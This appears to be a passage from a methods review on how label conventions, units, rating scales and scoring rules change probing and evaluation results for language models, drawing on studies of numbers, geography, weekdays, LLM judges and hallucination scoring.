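Other choices of linguistic theory can matter too. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) found that probing results for multilingual BERT changed substantially with the formalism used to label semantic roles (who did what to whom in a sentence). Newer methods often keep the dependency format. *Derivational Probing* (2025) traces how BERT builds up syntax from layer to layer. It relies on the structural probe, so it may not carry over to theories that group words into phrases.

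A convention can also affect the score when researchers prompt a model to produce a tree. Buzaaba and colleagues asked several large language models for SUD trees in their nine African languages. GPT-5.2 chose the right head for 40.4% of words with no examples and 66.5% with five. Five annotated sentences can hardly teach a model the grammar of Wolof, but they show which words the annotators treat as heads. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from learning the convention or the output format.

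Without examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right head for only 39% of the links between auxiliaries and their verbs. In some Yoruba sentences it made the main verb the root, whereas SUD makes the focus marker "ni" the root. The model's choice resembles a UD-style analysis, but Buzaaba and colleagues attribute such errors to difficulty with the constructions, and the auxiliary links remained hard even with examples. Converting the model's trees and also scoring them against UD would help show whether it was following UD conventions or struggling with the constructions.

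Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for structure that UD does not mark. They trained structural probes on UD trees and applied them to 13 language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In their analysis, the pronoun and the last verb are one link apart in all three questions. But in most layers of every model, the probe placed them closer together in the "think" question than in the "see" question, and farther apart in the "expect" question. The differences were about 0.1 to 0.3, compared with typical distances of 2 to 3.

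Chen and Chin explain the pattern with a theory from Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, in which the grammar builds sentences in chunks called phases. To apply this theory to activations, they have to assume that a model represents words in the same phase as closer together, and they call this only one possible account. They also replaced the activations at the main verb with those from a question of the other type, for example "think" for "expect". In 8 of the 13 models, this shifted the distances in all the ways the theory predicts.

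An annotation convention could still explain part of the result. Chen and Chin checked the one-link distance with a parser whose scheme is related to UD, and argue that the two schemes agree on the relevant links. But they acknowledge another analysis of "expect him to eat", in which "him" depends on "expect" and is therefore two links from "eat". If the UD training trees follow that analysis, the probe could have learned the larger distance from its labels. Swapping the main verb's activations would not clearly rule this out, because UD would then also attach the pronoun differently after "expect" than after "think".

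## Do units and zero points change how a model seems to represent numbers, places and dates?

Numerical labels are simpler to convert than dependency trees because the conversion needs only a formula, and researchers can often use algebra to predict its effect on a probe before training one. Changing the unit or the zero point usually has no effect. Taking a logarithm can have a large effect, as can changing where a circular quantity such as longitude starts and ends.

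### Shifts, units and logarithms

A regression probe predicts a number rather than a class. Its linear form is again a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

ŷ = w·h + b

The constant b is called the intercept. Researchers usually report R², the share of the variance in the labels that the probe explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the label of item i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average label. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the average every time gives 0.

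Suppose a researcher converts every label from y to ay + c, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Multiplying w and b by a, then adding c to b, converts the probe's predictions in the same way. Each error and each label's distance from the average are multiplied by a, so both sums of squares are multiplied by a² and R² stays the same. This also holds for ridge regression, a common variant that penalises large weights, as long as the penalty doesn't apply to b.

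Without an intercept, the zero matters. Say that one activation is −1, 0 and 1 for the years 1999, 2000 and 2001. The probe 2000 + h is perfect, but a probe with no constant can do no better than −1, 0 and 1, which is 2,000 years out each time. If the labels counted years from 2000, it would be perfect too. (In a real model, an activation that barely changes from item to item can stand in for b, so the damage should be smaller.)

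Taking logarithms also recodes positive numbers, but a weighted sum can't undo it. For example, an activation might rise by one with each of the nine powers of ten from 10 to 1,000,000,000. A linear probe on this activation has an R² of 1 when the labels are the logarithms and 0.36 when they are the numbers themselves, although the activation puts the numbers in the right order in both cases.

When a researcher takes logarithms, changing the unit only shifts the values, since log(ax) = log a + log x, and the intercept absorbs the shift. Moving the zero point before taking logarithms is no longer harmless, because it changes the relative spacing of the values. For example, the logarithms of 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced, but those of 2, 11 and 101 are not.

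### Where to cut the globe

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 language models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude as plain numbers. For the largest model, the linear probes reached an R² of 0.91, and a nonlinear probe reached only 0.93.

Longitude usually runs from −180 in the west to +180 in the east, and the two ends meet in the Pacific. A point at 179.9°E has the label 179.9, and a point at 179.9°W has the label −179.9. They are 0.2° apart, about 22 km at the equator, but their labels differ by

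179.9 − (−179.9) = 359.8

If a probe predicts 179.9 for both points, the squared error on the second is about 129,000, which equals the combined squared error of about 1,300 predictions that are each off by ten degrees.

Counting longitude from 0 to 360 instead only moves the jump in labels to Greenwich, where two points in London can have the labels 0.1 and 359.9. Changing a probe's intercept can't correct for this, because the new convention adds 360 to western longitudes and nothing to eastern ones. It would make no difference to Gurnee and Tegmark's separate probes for places in the contiguous United States, because every label there would rise by 360.

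The usual repair is to replace the longitude λ with two labels, cos λ and sin λ, which place it on a circle. The two Pacific points become (−1.000, 0.002) and (−1.000, −0.002), so they are neighbours again. Moving the zero by c now only rotates the circle:

cos(λ + c) = cos λ cos c − sin λ sin c

When a dataset labels a cyclic quantity with the sine and cosine of an angle, moving the zero point rotates the labels. Each new label is a weighted sum of the two old ones, so a linear probe can predict the new pair with the same total squared error.

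A circle still ignores the fact that a degree of longitude is half as long at 60° north as at the equator. Adding the latitude φ gives a point on a sphere:

(cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ)

When places are plotted as points on a sphere, the straight-line distance between them increases with the distance over the ground. Plain longitude would still fit better if a model's activations resemble a flat map with the Pacific split between its edges. Comparing the two targets on the same activations would help show which layout they resemble more closely.

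Nobody seems to have published that comparison, so no one has shown that the labelling convention affects results for places. Any effect on the overall R² is probably small, because few inhabited places lie close to the 180° line. *More than Correlation* (2023) also fitted a linear map to latitude and longitude, for the language models DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. It illustrates the DeBERTa-v2 results with cities in the United States, Britain, China and Japan, all far from the 180° line.

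Gurnee and Tegmark considered another way the geography could come from the labels. If a model represented only which country a place is in, a probe could still learn each country's average longitude from the labels. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. The largest model's error for the missing country rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe memorises how to convert it to human coordinates.

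They also coded dates as plain numbers, and R² for the largest model was 0.84 for the death years of historical figures and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. Their published formula for the probes has no intercept, so in principle the results depend on which year counts as zero. Centring the data first would remove this dependence, and there is no evidence that the choice of zero affected their scores.

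### Days and months

If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, they are adjacent in the week but at opposite ends of the scale. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) therefore labelled day d with cos(2πd/7) and sin(2πd/7). For months, they replaced 7 with 12.

A good fit to these labels would prove little by itself. Given enough activations, a linear probe can fit the seven days to any positions the labels assign, including a circle with the days in alphabetical order. Engels and colleagues found better evidence without using day labels. They grouped similar components from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many components, only a few of them active at once. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some groups showed the days and months in calendar order around a circle.

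They also tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In early layers, moving the activations to another day's point on the circle, with everything else held at its average, changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly.

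Labelling numbers as points on a circle does not guarantee that a probe will find a circle in a model's representations. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) fitted the same kind of probe to the last digit of numbers in two models trained on addition. The probe was right 84% of the time for the model trained on nine-digit sums and 11% of the time, near chance, for the one trained on three-digit sums.

With sine and cosine labels, starting the week on Sunday only rotates the circle. But the numbering did matter for a newer probe in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025). The probe learns its own sine waves, of the form a·sin(p + f·r), where r is an item's position in the list, counted from 0. For each day of the week, they trained the probe on the other six and tested it on that day, then did the same for months. In each of six models,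 it correctly identified 6 of the 7 days and 11 of the 12 months.

The probe always missed Monday and January. When the researchers reversed the lists, it missed Sunday and December instead. They suspect that the probe fails on any item whose label r is zero, because f·r is then zero whatever the frequency f is. Someone who had tried only the original order might have concluded that language models represent Monday unusually badly.

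Later work also casts doubt on the idea that the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggests that the gaps between days represent times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day's position by at most 6.3° around the circle, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activations along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. Weekdays in ordinary web text formed seven clusters with little between them. Sine and cosine labels therefore describe the order of the days well, but they also give values for points between days, such as day 2.5, which the model apparently doesn't use.

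### Is the code for numbers linear, logarithmic or made of digits?

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) show in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* that the logarithm of a number can be read off linearly. In all their experiments, the probe's label was log₂ x, which they chose for numerical stability. The title instead suggests evenly spaced numbers, with 200 as far from 100 as from 300. They used addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and three models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families. R² was high at every layer, and nonlinear probes did no better.

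Fewer than half of the probe's predictions came within 1% of the true number. R² can still be high, because a 1% error is only 0.014 on the log₂ scale, where the labels span about 30.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, describe the models' code for numbers as logarithmic. They took groups of numbers around successive powers of ten, projected the activations onto a line, and measured how much the gap between groups grows from one power to the next. A factor of 10 means position on the line follows the number itself, a factor of 1 means it follows the logarithm, and a factor below 1 means large numbers are compressed even more than on a logarithmic scale.

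They chose the line in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels and finds the direction in which the activations vary most. Partial least squares (PLS) finds a direction along which the activations vary with a target, here the plain number.

| Model | Growth factor, no target (PCA) | Growth factor, plain number as target (PLS) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
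| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

In every model, the target shifted the result towards even spacing. The comparison is imperfect because the two columns come from different layers and the PLS figure for Mistral-7B varied widely between runs. Even so, a researcher who had only the right-hand column would see much less compression.

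Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared distances between activations directly, which avoided having to choose a target for a probe. For 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in a Llama model, differences between logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variance in these distances at the best layers, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. Zhu and colleagues had trained their probes on logarithms, so there was little contradiction between their results and these, although Cacioli claims to resolve one and describes their probes as favouring a linear target over a logarithmic one. The more recent *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also trains its probes on a logarithmic target, log₂ x.

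A more serious rival explanation is that models represent numbers digit by digit. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, noticed that when a model gets a sum such as 833 wrong, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. They trained probes that used a separate circle for each digit, with labels cos(2πt/10) and sin(2πt/10) for the digit t, and tested them on numbers up to 2,000. The probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes that used a single circle for the whole number were right less than 1% of the time.

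The spacing of the targets explains part of that contrast. On a circle with 2,000 positions, neighbours are 0.18° apart, so an error of 0.1° already gives the wrong number. Neighbouring base-10 digits are 36° apart. But spacing can't explain why base 10 did best. In base 9, where 375 is written as 456, neighbouring digits are even further apart, at 40°, yet accuracy in bases other than 10 was typically below 20%, with base 5 somewhat better.

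Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, ran the most direct comparison. They tried four kinds of probe on the same activations, the vectors with which models first represent the numbers 0 to 999. The probes were based on the plain value, its logarithm, binary digits and sine waves of several frequencies. The sine-wave probes were consistently the most accurate, and were nearly perfect in most models. This fits the digit account fairly well, since a wave that repeats every ten numbers depends only on the last digit. Štefánik and colleagues later extended the result to numbers in ordinary sentences and to activations throughout six models.

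Most of the disagreement about what the activations contain comes from differences in what the probes are trained to predict. Going from 8,341 to 8,342 changes log₂ x by less than 0.0002, so a probe for log₂ x can ignore the last digit and still have an excellent R². The same step moves the last digit 36° around its circle, but 12 and 9,992 share a position on that circle. A network with thousands of activations has room for both kinds of information, and Levy and Geva allow that it may contain several representations at once. Cacioli's data could hardly have shown a representation of the last digit, because every number above 9 in the set ends in 0 or 5.

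It is harder to tell which code models use to calculate, partly because the teams counted success differently. Zhu and colleagues pushed activations along their probe's direction and counted any larger answer as a success, which happened up to 73% of the time. Levy and Geva counted a success only when one specific digit changed by five and the others stayed the same. This happened in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with under 1% for a version of Zhu and colleagues' method aimed at a specific number.

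Kadlčík and colleagues found some evidence that the waves matter for addition. Their probe decoded four numbers incorrectly in a small Llama model. When they adjusted those numbers' vectors to fit the wave pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. But another model they tested, OLMo 2 32B, shows little of the pattern and still got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

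## How do the zero, range and end labels of a rating scale change the ratings?

Raters see the numbers on a scale before they decide, so changing the numbers can change their ratings. For example, subtracting 5 turns a scale from 0 to 10 into one from −5 to +5, but if raters respond to the new numbers, no formula can recover the ratings they would have given on the old scale. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't cause this problem, because the measurement has already taken place.

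### How people read a zero

In July 1988, interviewers for the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked 1,032 West German adults how successful they had been in life. They answered on an 11-step ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The steps were numbered from 0 to 10 for a randomly chosen group and from −5 to +5 for the rest. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, report that 34% of people with the 0 to 10 ladder chose a number from 0 to 5, while only 13% of those with the −5 to +5 ladder chose one of the equivalent steps, −5 to 0. With both ladders coded from 0 to 10, the average was 6.4 for the first group and 7.3 for the second.

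They favour the explanation that "not at all successful" is ambiguous, suggesting a lack of success next to a 0 but failure next to a −5. Someone who has had neither great successes nor great failures might therefore choose a low number on the 0 to 10 ladder but a number near the middle of the ladder that starts at −5. In psychologists' terms, the numbers from 0 to 10 suggest a unipolar construct, which runs from none of a quality to a lot of it. Negative numbers suggest a bipolar construct, which runs from one quality to its opposite with a neutral point in between.

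People may also dislike giving themselves a negative score. Schwarz and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt it is the main reason, partly because the effect also appeared when they repeated the study with 101 students using an anonymous questionnaire. The signed scale raised the students' average rating of their own success from 5.96 to 7.38, but it also raised their average rating of their parents' success from 7.04 to 8.13. Changing the label at the low end from "unsuccessful" to "not so successful" did not alter the effect of the numbers.

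In another experiment, 22 students read someone else's answer about how satisfied he was with his health. If he had chosen 1 on the scale from 0 to 10, they guessed on average that he had made 1.0 visits to a doctor in the past month. If he had chosen −4 on the signed scale, which is also one step from the bottom, they guessed 2.2 visits. The students were not rating themselves, so pride is unlikely to explain the difference. *The numeric values of rating scales*, a later study of 412 adults, replicated the original effect in mail and telephone surveys.

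### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Researchers now often ask language models to rate texts, and different teams use different scales. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) tested how much the choice of scale matters by asking five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to rate the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments.

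Each model rated each text on 16 scales, which combined three design elements:

- **Format:** any number in the range (continuous), or whole numbers only (ordinal).
- **Range:** 3, 5, 11 or 21 points.
- **Sign:** signed scales centred on zero, such as −5 to +5, or unsigned ones, such as 0 to 10.

To compare the scales, Jo and colleagues converted every rating r to a normalized score z between 0 and 1:

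z = (r − a) / (b − a)

Here a is the lowest number on the scale and b the highest. The researchers then divided the scores into low, middle and high thirds. (Dividing a toxicity scale into classes also requires choosing where to cut it.) Finally, they compared pairs of scales that differed in only one design element.

| Element changed | Average shift in normalized score | Texts that changed category |
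|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Some of this shift is rounding. On a 3-point scale with whole numbers only, the normalized score has to be 0, 0.5 or 1. If a rater's judgements never changed and were spread evenly from 0 to 1, rounding them to the nearest of these values would move them by 0.125 on average. The models' scores moved by not much more than that, 0.146, when the format of a 3-point scale changed. But on 21-point scales they moved by 0.078, and rounding would account for only about 0.013. Models can also give different answers to an identical prompt, and the figures do not separate this random variation from the effect of the scale.

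Changing one design element moved 8% to 10% of texts to a different category for sentiment, 13% to 15% for political leaning and 29% to 40% for toxicity. Sentiment and political leaning are two-sided, while toxicity runs from none to extreme. Toxicity was also the only task where changing the sign clearly had the largest effect.

### Why a signed scale makes comments look more toxic

On continuous scales, the models put 12% to 22% of the comments in the high-toxicity category when the scale had no negative numbers, and 47% to 52% when it did. The prompt told them to give a text with no toxicity the lowest score, which is −5 on a scale from −5 to +5. Jo and colleagues infer from the ratings that the models tended to treat 0 as "not toxic" instead.

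Suppose that a model gives a mildly toxic comment a 3. On a scale from 0 to 10, this normalizes to

(3 − 0) / 10 = 0.3

and the comment is in the low category. On a scale from −5 to +5, the same 3 becomes

(3 + 5) / 10 = 0.8

and the comment is in the high category.

A more careful rater might allow for the fact that the signed scale has only five steps above zero, and halve the rating to 1.5. This helps less than one might expect, because the formula still treats −5 as the point of no toxicity:

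| Comment | Rating, 0 to 10 | Normalized | Rating, −5 to +5, with 0 as "not toxic" | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 0 | 0.00 (low) | 0 | 0.50 (middle) |
| Mild | 3 | 0.30 (low) | 1.5 | 0.65 (middle) |
| Moderate | 5 | 0.50 (middle) | 2.5 | 0.75 (high) |
| Severe | 9 | 0.90 (high) | 4.5 | 0.95 (high) |

The comments fall in the same order on both scales, so the choice of scale would change a researcher's conclusion about how many comments are highly toxic, but not about which are worse. If this account is right, part of the problem is the normalization formula, which is correct only if rater and researcher agree on which number means "none". Jo and colleagues caution that toxicity was the only one-sided construct they tested, so something else about it could be responsible.

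Giving the models a detailed rubric, which for toxicity covered harassment, attacks on identity, insults, profanity and threats, changed their average sensitivity to each design element by less than one percentage point. If the ratings had shifted because "toxicity" was too vague, the rubric should have made them steadier, so this suggests that the instability comes from turning a judgement into a number. In the three open models, raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest reduced the share of texts that changed category with the sign by only 2.6 percentage points.

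Based on the human labels, 43% of the comments fall in the high category, which is closer to the models' results on signed scales than on unsigned ones. This doesn't show that signed scales are better, because each label is the share of annotators who called a comment toxic. A comment that all ten annotators found mildly toxic would get the highest label. Jo and colleagues recommend unsigned scales for one-sided constructs, with the lowest number meaning absence. Schwarz and colleagues had given much the same advice for surveys of people.

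### Which range brings models closest to people?

Scales that all start at zero can still differ in range. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o, rated 150 items from six benchmarks on all three scales. The raters could use fractions, so a shorter scale did not force them to be less precise. The students rated the same dataset on different scales in sessions about a week or more apart.

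Many studies of AI judges report the correlation between a model's ratings and people's. Correlation ignores any constant difference between them. If people rate three answers 1, 2 and 3 and a model rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model is two points too generous every time. Li and colleagues therefore used a version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) that measures absolute agreement:

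ICC = (I − E) / (I + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(R − E))

Here n is the number of items and k the number of raters. I measures how much the items differ in their average rating, R how much the raters differ in theirs, and E the variation left over. In the example, I = 2, R = 6 and E = 0, so

ICC = 2 / (2 + (2/3) × 6) = 0.33

Li and colleagues compared people with models by treating the students' average rating as one rater and the models' average as the other. The table shows the ICC on each scale.

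| Benchmark | What raters judged | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | **0.928** |
| MoralChoice | Moral decisions | **0.891** | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | **0.862** | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | Summaries | **0.582** | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of answers | **0.565** | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | Replies to open-ended requests | 0.517 | **0.570** | 0.470 |
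| All items | | **0.853** | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The evidence that 0–5 is better than 0–100 is weak, because its overall lead is only 0.013. When Li and colleagues varied how random the model's output was, Gemini's agreement with people on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784. This spread of 0.08 is larger than the difference between any two scales over all items.

The low result for 0–10 is clearer, but it may reflect the students more than the models. The six men agreed with one another less on 0–10 (ICC 0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904) or 0–100 (0.898), while the six women were about equally consistent on all three scales. The models agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales. With so few raters, a couple who used the 0–10 scale unusually could have lowered the result.

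The ICC also depends on how much the items differ from one another. On the 0–5 scale, the average gap between human and model ratings was about a tenth of the scale for both STS-B and SummEval, but the ICC was 0.905 for STS-B and 0.582 for SummEval. If nearly all the summaries are similar in quality, a judge can give ratings close to the human ones and still fail to tell the better summaries from the worse.

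Li and colleagues also checked how consistent each model's ratings were across the three scales, after converting all ratings to the range from 0 to 1. The average ICC was about 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for MT-Bench. The high toxicity figure does not necessarily contradict the large effects that Jo and colleagues found, because Li and colleagues' scales had no negative numbers, and an ICC can stay high while many texts near a boundary change category.

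### Which conclusions survive a new scale?

Replacing multiple choice with a rating scale can change a model's apparent opinion. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, give the example of a girl who finds her maths class too easy and a boy who is afraid of failing it. When asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 12B chose "undetermined" from a list of options but answered "the boy" when it could reply freely. When asked to rate from 1 to 5 how far it agreed that the boy is bad at maths, it chose 1, "strongly disagree". Across three models, the answer format substantially changed the measured gender bias and reversed some rankings.

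Agreement scales also have no option for "can't tell", so when the story did not contain the answer, Merzlyakova and colleagues counted ratings in the middle as the nearest equivalent. But a 3 out of 5 could also mean that the model half agrees.

Even if the ratings stay the same, a comparison of averages can depend on how far apart the steps of the scale are. Suppose one chatbot gets a 3 for every reply, while another gets a 1 for half its replies and a 4 for the rest. The averages are 3 and 2.5. If the step from 3 to 4 is really three times as large as the others, the 4 should count as 6, and the second chatbot has the higher average, 3.5. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a paper on survey data, notes that changing the step sizes while keeping the steps in order can in principle reverse virtually all findings from agreement scales. How much this should worry researchers depends on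 how extreme a change the reversal requires.

In a study of emotion, the main conclusion survived a change of scale although the rankings did not. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, needed a strong emotion to induce in language models before a gambling game. Six models imagined emotional scenes and rated them for valence (v, how pleasant they are) from −1 to +1 and for arousal (a, how excited or tense they are) from 0 to 1. The strength of an emotion was its distance from a neutral point:

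distance = √(v² + (a − 0.5)²)

If arousal also runs from −1 to +1, every difference in arousal doubles, so it counts for more:

distance = √(v² + 4(a − 0.5)²)

Ho and colleagues report the distances for three choices of scale:

| Emotion | Valence −1 to +1, arousal 0 to 1 | Both −1 to +1 | Both 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | **0.849** | 0.910 | 0.411 |
| Anger | 0.761 | **1.009** | 0.455 |
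| Anxiety | 0.724 | 0.982 | **0.475** |
| Sadness | 0.516 | 0.535 | 0.220 |

A different emotion is rated strongest on each scale, so one column can't show that models feel or express happiness most strongly. But anger is always first or second, and its ratings are always the most or second most tightly clustered. The decision to use anger in the game therefore did not depend on the scale, nor did the choice of which four models to keep.

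Conversion alone can't explain all the differences in the table. Converting both axes from a −1 to +1 scale to a 0 to 1 scale halves every distance, so it can't change the order of the distances, yet anger and anxiety swap places. Perhaps the models rated the scenes again on the new scale, or some of the published figures are wrong.

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports a different kind of check that used human ratings of emotions from other datasets. Every retested conclusion held except the one about a negative control, a comparison meant to show no effect.

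Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, avoided an ambiguous zero in valence ratings by having ten models rate words on two scales from 0 to 3, one for how positive they are and one for how negative. Zero meant "not positive" on the first scale and "not negative" on the second. Subtracting the negative rating from the positive one then gave a single score from −3 to +3. This loses information, because if "bittersweet" gets a 2 on both scales and "table" gets a 0 on both, both words score 0.

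For arousal, the models' scale ran from 1 for "excited" to 9 for "calm", the reverse of the scale used for the published human ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff replaced each model rating x with 10 − x before correlating the models' ratings with people's. Without this step, the correlation would have had the same size but the opposite sign.

The difference between the absence of a quality and its opposite can matter even when the model never sees a rating scale. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) scored a model's reaction to good or bad news by comparing the probabilities of positive and negative words at the start of its reply. Most words on the main negative list were neutral, such as "okay", "noted" and "fine". One alternative list had "unfortunately" and "sadly" instead.

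With every list, good news raised the average score and bad news lowered it in all three models. But for the largest model, bad news lowered the score by 9.2 with the main list and by 20.2 with the alternative list. These two lists differed in their positive words as well as their neutral words, so the neutral words may not explain the whole gap. The lists agreed only partly on which prompts produced the strongest reactions, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.87.

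## Can a scoring rule or a reference point create a ranking, a jump or a trend?

Changing a rating scale may change how raters answer, but a conclusion can also change when every answer and label stays the same. Researchers still have to decide how many points each answer earns and what scale to plot the results on.

### Should "I don't know" score zero?

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 40 with a response such as "I don't know".

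| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One point per right answer | **60** | 55 |
| The same, minus one point per wrong answer | 60 − 40 = 20 | 55 − 5 = **50** |

Most benchmarks use the first rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10, and an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a reply rated as fair despite containing invented facts.

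Under the first rule, a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and an abstention scores zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why language models keep hallucinating, or stating plausible falsehoods, because developers tune models to do well on these tests and the models learn to guess when unsure. In their view, adding a few special tests for hallucination would change little as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing. Their proof covers only which answers score highest. It would take empirical evidence to establish how much of models' actual guessing comes from the benchmarks.

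The remedy they propose is a penalty. If a wrong answer costs c points, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p)c

which is above zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set c / (1 + c) equal to t and solve for c:

c = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% requires 9 points. For 75%, the formula gives 3, but Kalai and colleagues print 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.

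Someone has to choose t, and the choice can decide the ranking. Model A scores 60 − 40c and model B scores 55 − 5c, so they tie when c is 1/7, which corresponds to a threshold of 12.5%. If A is B with guessing added, that threshold equals the accuracy of the guesses, because A got 5 of the 40 extra questions right. A therefore deserves its lead only if an answer with a one-in-eight chance of being right is worth having. It probably is when, for example, someone is trying to remember a film title and can check the guess with a quick search.

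Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for an error depends on the harm it would do, which varies between uses. They suggest stating the threshold in each question's instructions, which would make even an arbitrary threshold fair because a model could adjust its behaviour to it. Two models could still swap places when the threshold changes, but neither would lose points for misjudging an unstated rule.

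Exams for people have long used such penalties, and Kalai and colleagues cite India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT. AA-Omniscience, an AI benchmark that the testing firm Artificial Analysis released in 2025, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention. This implies a confidence threshold of 50%, above which answering raises the expected score.

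Counting abstentions as errors merges two classes that readers can't separate using the accuracy score alone. Some honesty datasets draw the boundary elsewhere and count "no comment" as a truthful answer. A benchmark that publishes the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions lets readers apply their own penalty.

### When does a gradual gain look like a sudden ability?

Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent" abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). On some tasks, small models did no better than chance, and performance rose sharply once models passed a certain size. If abilities can appear without warning, we can learn little from tests on today's models about what larger ones will do.

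Part of the suddenness of a jump can come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer consists of five tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match benchmark gives credit only if all five are right, which happens with probability p⁵.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Average number of tokens right | Exact match (p⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
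| 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.59 |

Both steps in p are the same size, but the first adds 14 percentage points to the exact-match score and the second adds 42.

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued on these grounds that emergent abilities might be a mirage. They rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), they described the improvement on this measure as smooth and predictable. The argument is still part of the standard account of emergent abilities, for example in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

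In the five-token example, the two scores always put models in the same order and differ only in spacing. Whether a rise is sudden depends on spacing, which is not meaningful on an ordinal scale as Stevens defined it. Real partial-credit scores, however, are often not recodings of exact match. The 2025 survey gives the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 is only one edit away from the correct one, but it is wrong by 7,000.

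*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar problem in a word-unscrambling task. Edit distance hardly distinguished easy questions from hard ones and correlated only weakly with exact match. A smooth curve on such a score could mean that the score measures something other than the ability to solve the task.

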